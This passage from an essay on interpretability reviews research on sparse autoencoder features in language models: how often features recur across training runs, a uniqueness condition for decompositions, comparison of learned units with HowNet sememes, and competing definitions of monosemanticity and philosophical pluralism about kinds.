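Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and got a higher figure: on average, two runs shared about 75% of their features. Their test was easier to pass because it compared only output directions. Their SAEs also had only 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features.

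A similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be as much as 46 degrees apart, so a "shared" feature can differ noticeably between runs. But a similarity of 0.7 is still far above chance, because GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space nearly always have a similarity within 0.1 of zero.

How much recurs also depends on the type of SAE. The table gives results for GPT-2 with about 60 features active per token. ReLU is the basic design, TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

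| SAE type | Variation accounted for | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The features that almost never recur matter less than their number suggests. They are active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels tend to describe fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Their share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8%.

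Gerasimov and colleagues think that many of these features are different descriptions of the same thing. If the activations for some group of features all lie in one plane, many pairs of axes can describe that plane, and each run may end up with a different pair. They tested the idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions, in which 80 features were spread out and 20 lay in a single plane. The spread-out features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the region they occupied. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupy similar regions from run to run, but these regions are much broader than a plane, so the explanation probably doesn't cover every unstable feature.

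Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than automated label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across runs, but the labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found. A feature that recurs is therefore more likely to reflect something the network learned. It isn't necessarily a better unit, because every run is trained to keep few features active. For example, the base64 feature could recur in every small SAE and its three parts in every large one, and "starts with L, except for lion" could recur too.

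### A condition for a unique decomposition

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, are more optimistic. They define the basic units of a network, which they call atoms, as directions that overlap very little and can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild its activations. They score a candidate set of units on fidelity, the share of variation in the activations that the units account for, and on stability, which concerns whether the units can be told apart. Despite its name, stability doesn't measure whether a second training run would find the same units.

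The stability score rests on a theorem. Let K be the largest number of units active at once, and μ the largest overlap between any two units, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. If

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

then each activation has only one decomposition into K or fewer of the units. To see why, imagine that an activation had two. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K units that added up to zero. But for units of length 1, the squared length of such a combination is at least 1 − (2K − 1)μ times the sum of the squared strengths. Under the condition this is more than zero, so the units can't cancel out.

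The triangle of features A, B and C fails the condition for K = 2 because any two of its directions overlap by 1/2, and the limit is 1/3. A and B together produce the activity (0.5, 0.87), and so does C at a strength of −1, so an observer who allowed negative strengths couldn't tell which had occurred. With 50 active units, the limit on overlap is only about 0.01.

Few real dictionaries meet the condition for every pair of units and every input. The stability score is therefore the largest share of pairs and inputs for which it holds, after setting aside the worst ones. Hu and colleagues compared several types of SAE with a new one, BiJumpReLU, in which each feature has a positive and a negative threshold and can be active in either direction. These are the results for Gemma2-2B on Wikipedia text, with both scores out of 100:

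| SAE type | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, 50 active | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| TopK, 20 active | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU did best on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, which included two image generators, and its stability was always above 98. Across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE type, meanings also tended to be clearer when stability was higher (rank correlation 0.71). To score meaning, a language model or a person looked at up to ten examples that activated a feature and counted how many fitted one specific idea.

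A stability of 99.8 still leaves nearly 50 million overlapping pairs of features, because the SAE had about 221,000 features and 0.2% of their roughly 24 billion pairs is that many. The theorem requires all pairs to meet the condition. Each SAE was also trained on only about 300,000 activations, little more than one per feature, so high fidelity is less surprising than it would be with billions.

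The more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the list of units as given. In a layer of two neurons with one unit along each neuron's axis, for example, the overlap is 0, every activation has exactly one decomposition, and both scores are perfect. Rotating the pair of units by 45 degrees gives different units, and both scores are still perfect. The condition therefore guarantees that a given list decomposes each activation in only one way, but more than one list can meet the condition.

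Hu and colleagues also prove that if activations are sums of a few nearly separate units, with strengths within certain limits, then some SAE with thresholds recovers those units exactly. This is a good reason to use thresholds. But the proof doesn't show that training will find that SAE, and it assumes that the network has such units, which Leask and colleagues doubt.

### Comparing units with a dictionary of meanings

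Hu and colleagues then asked whether their units match human concepts. They used HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings with 2,540 semantic primitives called sememes, such as "morning" and "bacteria". Each sememe has a set of dictionary entries, and each unit has a set of entries that activate it, so the researchers could measure how well the two sets agree. Precision (P) is the share of the unit's entries that belong to the sememe, and recall (R) is the share of the sememe's entries that activate the unit. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R) and is 1 for a perfect match.

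They kept the 2,135 sememes with at least two entries and found the best single unit for each, in any layer of the model. They then built a combination of units for each sememe by repeatedly adding whichever unit most improved the match between the sememe and all the entries covered so far, until no unit helped or the combination reached 800 units. The table gives averages over sememes.

| Model | Precision, best single unit | Recall, best single unit | F1, best single unit | F1, combination | Units in combination |
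|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

Only about 1% of sememes matched a single unit, and most needed more than six. Two units covered all eight entries for "Malawi", along with "Kwacha", the country's currency. "Day", with 761 entries, needed 166 units in Gemma2-2B. Some of the mismatches came from omissions in HowNet. The units for "day" covered 95 entries that HowNet doesn't list there, including Christmas Day and Halloween, and Hu and colleagues judged that 45 of them clearly belonged.

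The high scores for combinations are weaker evidence than they look, because the search can score well with units that have little to do with the sememe. It accepted any unit with a precision of at least 0.5. Suppose that each entry for "bacteria" activated a different unit, which also responded to one unrelated entry. Every such unit would qualify, and together they would cover all the bacteria entries and an equal number of unrelated ones, for a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The scores of about 0.8 should be compared with 0.67 rather than zero.

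The units that the search chose for "bacteria" do look partly like this. It chose 109 units for 371 entries, and they also covered "game theory", "free port" and "state funeral". The SAEs seem to have learned from the same roughly 123,000 entries that Hu and colleagues used for the comparison, and each layer's SAE had more than 140,000 features, enough to give every entry its own. Hu and colleagues found that combinations drawn from a wider range of layers didn't score higher, but this doesn't address the number of units. A better check would repeat the search after shuffling which entries belong to which sememe.

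Hu and colleagues conclude that human categories are composites that networks build from finer pieces. This fits the finding that larger sememes have more units. It also fits the precision of the best single units. On average, more than 60% of the entries that activate such a unit belong to its matched sememe. But a smaller SAE would probably have had fewer and broader units, as with base64, so the fineness may come from the dictionary rather than the network.

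The result also seems to conflict with the one for Einstein. Leask and colleagues found that a narrow feature, Einstein, consists of broad ones such as "scientist" and "German", whereas Hu and colleagues found that a broad category consists of narrow units. Both can be true, because we can break a person down into properties or break a category such as "scientist" down into members, including Einstein and Curie. Which unit is basic depends on which breakdown we use.

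Alternatively, HowNet may be the wrong standard of comparison. It records one team's way of sorting dictionary entries, and some of the choices are odd. "Cockneyfy", for example, comes under "capital", presumably because of London. Grouping words this way would do little to help a network predict text. A mismatch with HowNet therefore doesn't show that the network's categories are alien, and another human classification might fit them better.

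It would help to know how these units affect the rest of the network. If suppressing the 40 units for "morning" in Gemma2-2B disrupted the model's text about mornings and little else, and later layers responded to all 40 in a similar way, the network would have a category of morning made of parts. If each unit had its own unrelated effects, "morning" would be only our name for the collection. The HowNet comparison records only which entries activate each unit, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

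### Five tests for a single meaning

Part of the disagreement about units comes from the word "monosemantic". According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers use five different tests for whether a unit has one meaning:

- It responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
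- It has a single causal role in the network's computation.
- It doesn't divide into smaller components.

One unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 responds to citations and astronomical tables, which don't look like a coherent set, but it seems to have a single causal role. The Einstein feature has a very short description but divides into parts. The unit for Socrates and Los Angeles fails the coherence test but has a short, accurate label.

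The paper's solution is to use the tests for different purposes. Some, presumably including coherent inputs, provide evidence of a single meaning without settling the matter. Others, such as a short description, pick out units that are convenient for people. The paper defines a unit as monosemantic if it corresponds to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the network's computation, and if dividing it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

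On this definition, the base64 feature can be monosemantic for one question and not for another. It is a good unit for explaining how a model recognises encoded data, but we need the three smaller features to explain why the model expects a digit next rather than a letter. Splitting therefore does not imply that one dictionary is wrong. The absorbed feature is still defective, since no level of detail explains why "lion" should be an exception.

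Zhang and Wang also treat monosemanticity as relative to a list of concepts at a stated level of detail. In their view, features and concepts would ideally match one to one. An SAE with fewer features than there are concepts has to omit or combine some concepts, and one with more will have some idle or duplicate features. This explains why an SAE's size matters so much, but it can't be used to choose a size, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model.

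The weak point of both proposals is the phrase "level of detail". Francken and colleagues raised the same difficulty for brain mechanisms. The definition is still an improvement, because a researcher who has to state the level of detail can't quietly change it when a unit turns out to be divisible.

A unit could have one causal role without being interpretable in isolation, though people often conflate the two. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, points out that much work on SAEs assumes that each unit stands for something a person can interpret in isolation, which he calls the monosemanticity assumption. A unit that violates this assumption might make sense only alongside other units, or it might track a distinction for which people have no concept, as those who look for xeno-representations suspect.

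### More than one good classification

If the right units depend on the question, perhaps there is no single correct list. The philosopher John Dupré defends this kind of pluralism for biology and other sciences, which he calls "promiscuous realism". He argues that things can legitimately be sorted into kinds in many ways, each based on real similarities, and that our purposes determine which to use. For example, botanists traditionally placed onions and garlic in the lily family. A cook has no use for that grouping, but neither the cook nor the botanist is mistaken.

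The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi explains how categories can depend on our interests and still be right or wrong. In his book *Cognitive Ontology*, he distinguishes kinds, which are in the world, from categories, which are our concepts of them. He thinks of kinds as "nodes in causal networks", properties whose causal connections bring other properties with them, though these connections can have exceptions. Our interests determine which causal structures we study but don't change those structures, except where people are part of the process.

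Applied to networks, this would allow both the base64 feature and its three parts to be kinds, provided each has regular effects of its own. It also gives a reason not to expect psychology's categories to match the brain's. Khalidi argues that a psychological category can be valid without coinciding with any neural structure or process. If so, the poor results for task switching in Lenartowicz's classifier are no reason for psychologists to drop the category, as long as it helps explain what people do.

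He adds that we can't check our categories directly against the world, because we have access to the world only through some set of categories. We can only see how well they let us generalise, explain and predict. This standard is sensible, but under it a badly chosen category may survive for a long time if nobody tries a rival.

Revision still has a point under pluralism. A defender of any category can say that it serves some purpose, but some categories serve a given purpose better than others. One base64 feature is better for flagging encoded data in messages than three that each miss part of it, while three are better for predicting the next character. "Starts with L, except for lion" is worse than "starts with L" for both purposes, and for any other that involves first letters. Its only advantage is that rebuilding the activations takes slightly fewer active features.

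Some categories also serve many purposes at once. A feature that recurs across training runs, predicts what the model will do when someone changes the feature, and works on new kinds of text is a better candidate than one that does well only on the measure its makers chose. Researchers can therefore rank categories even if no single list is best for every purpose, but only if they name the purpose and the test before they see the results. Otherwise, they can always defend a category that fails as an account of brain mechanisms as a useful summary of behaviour, and one that fails at that as a convenient way to organise the literature.
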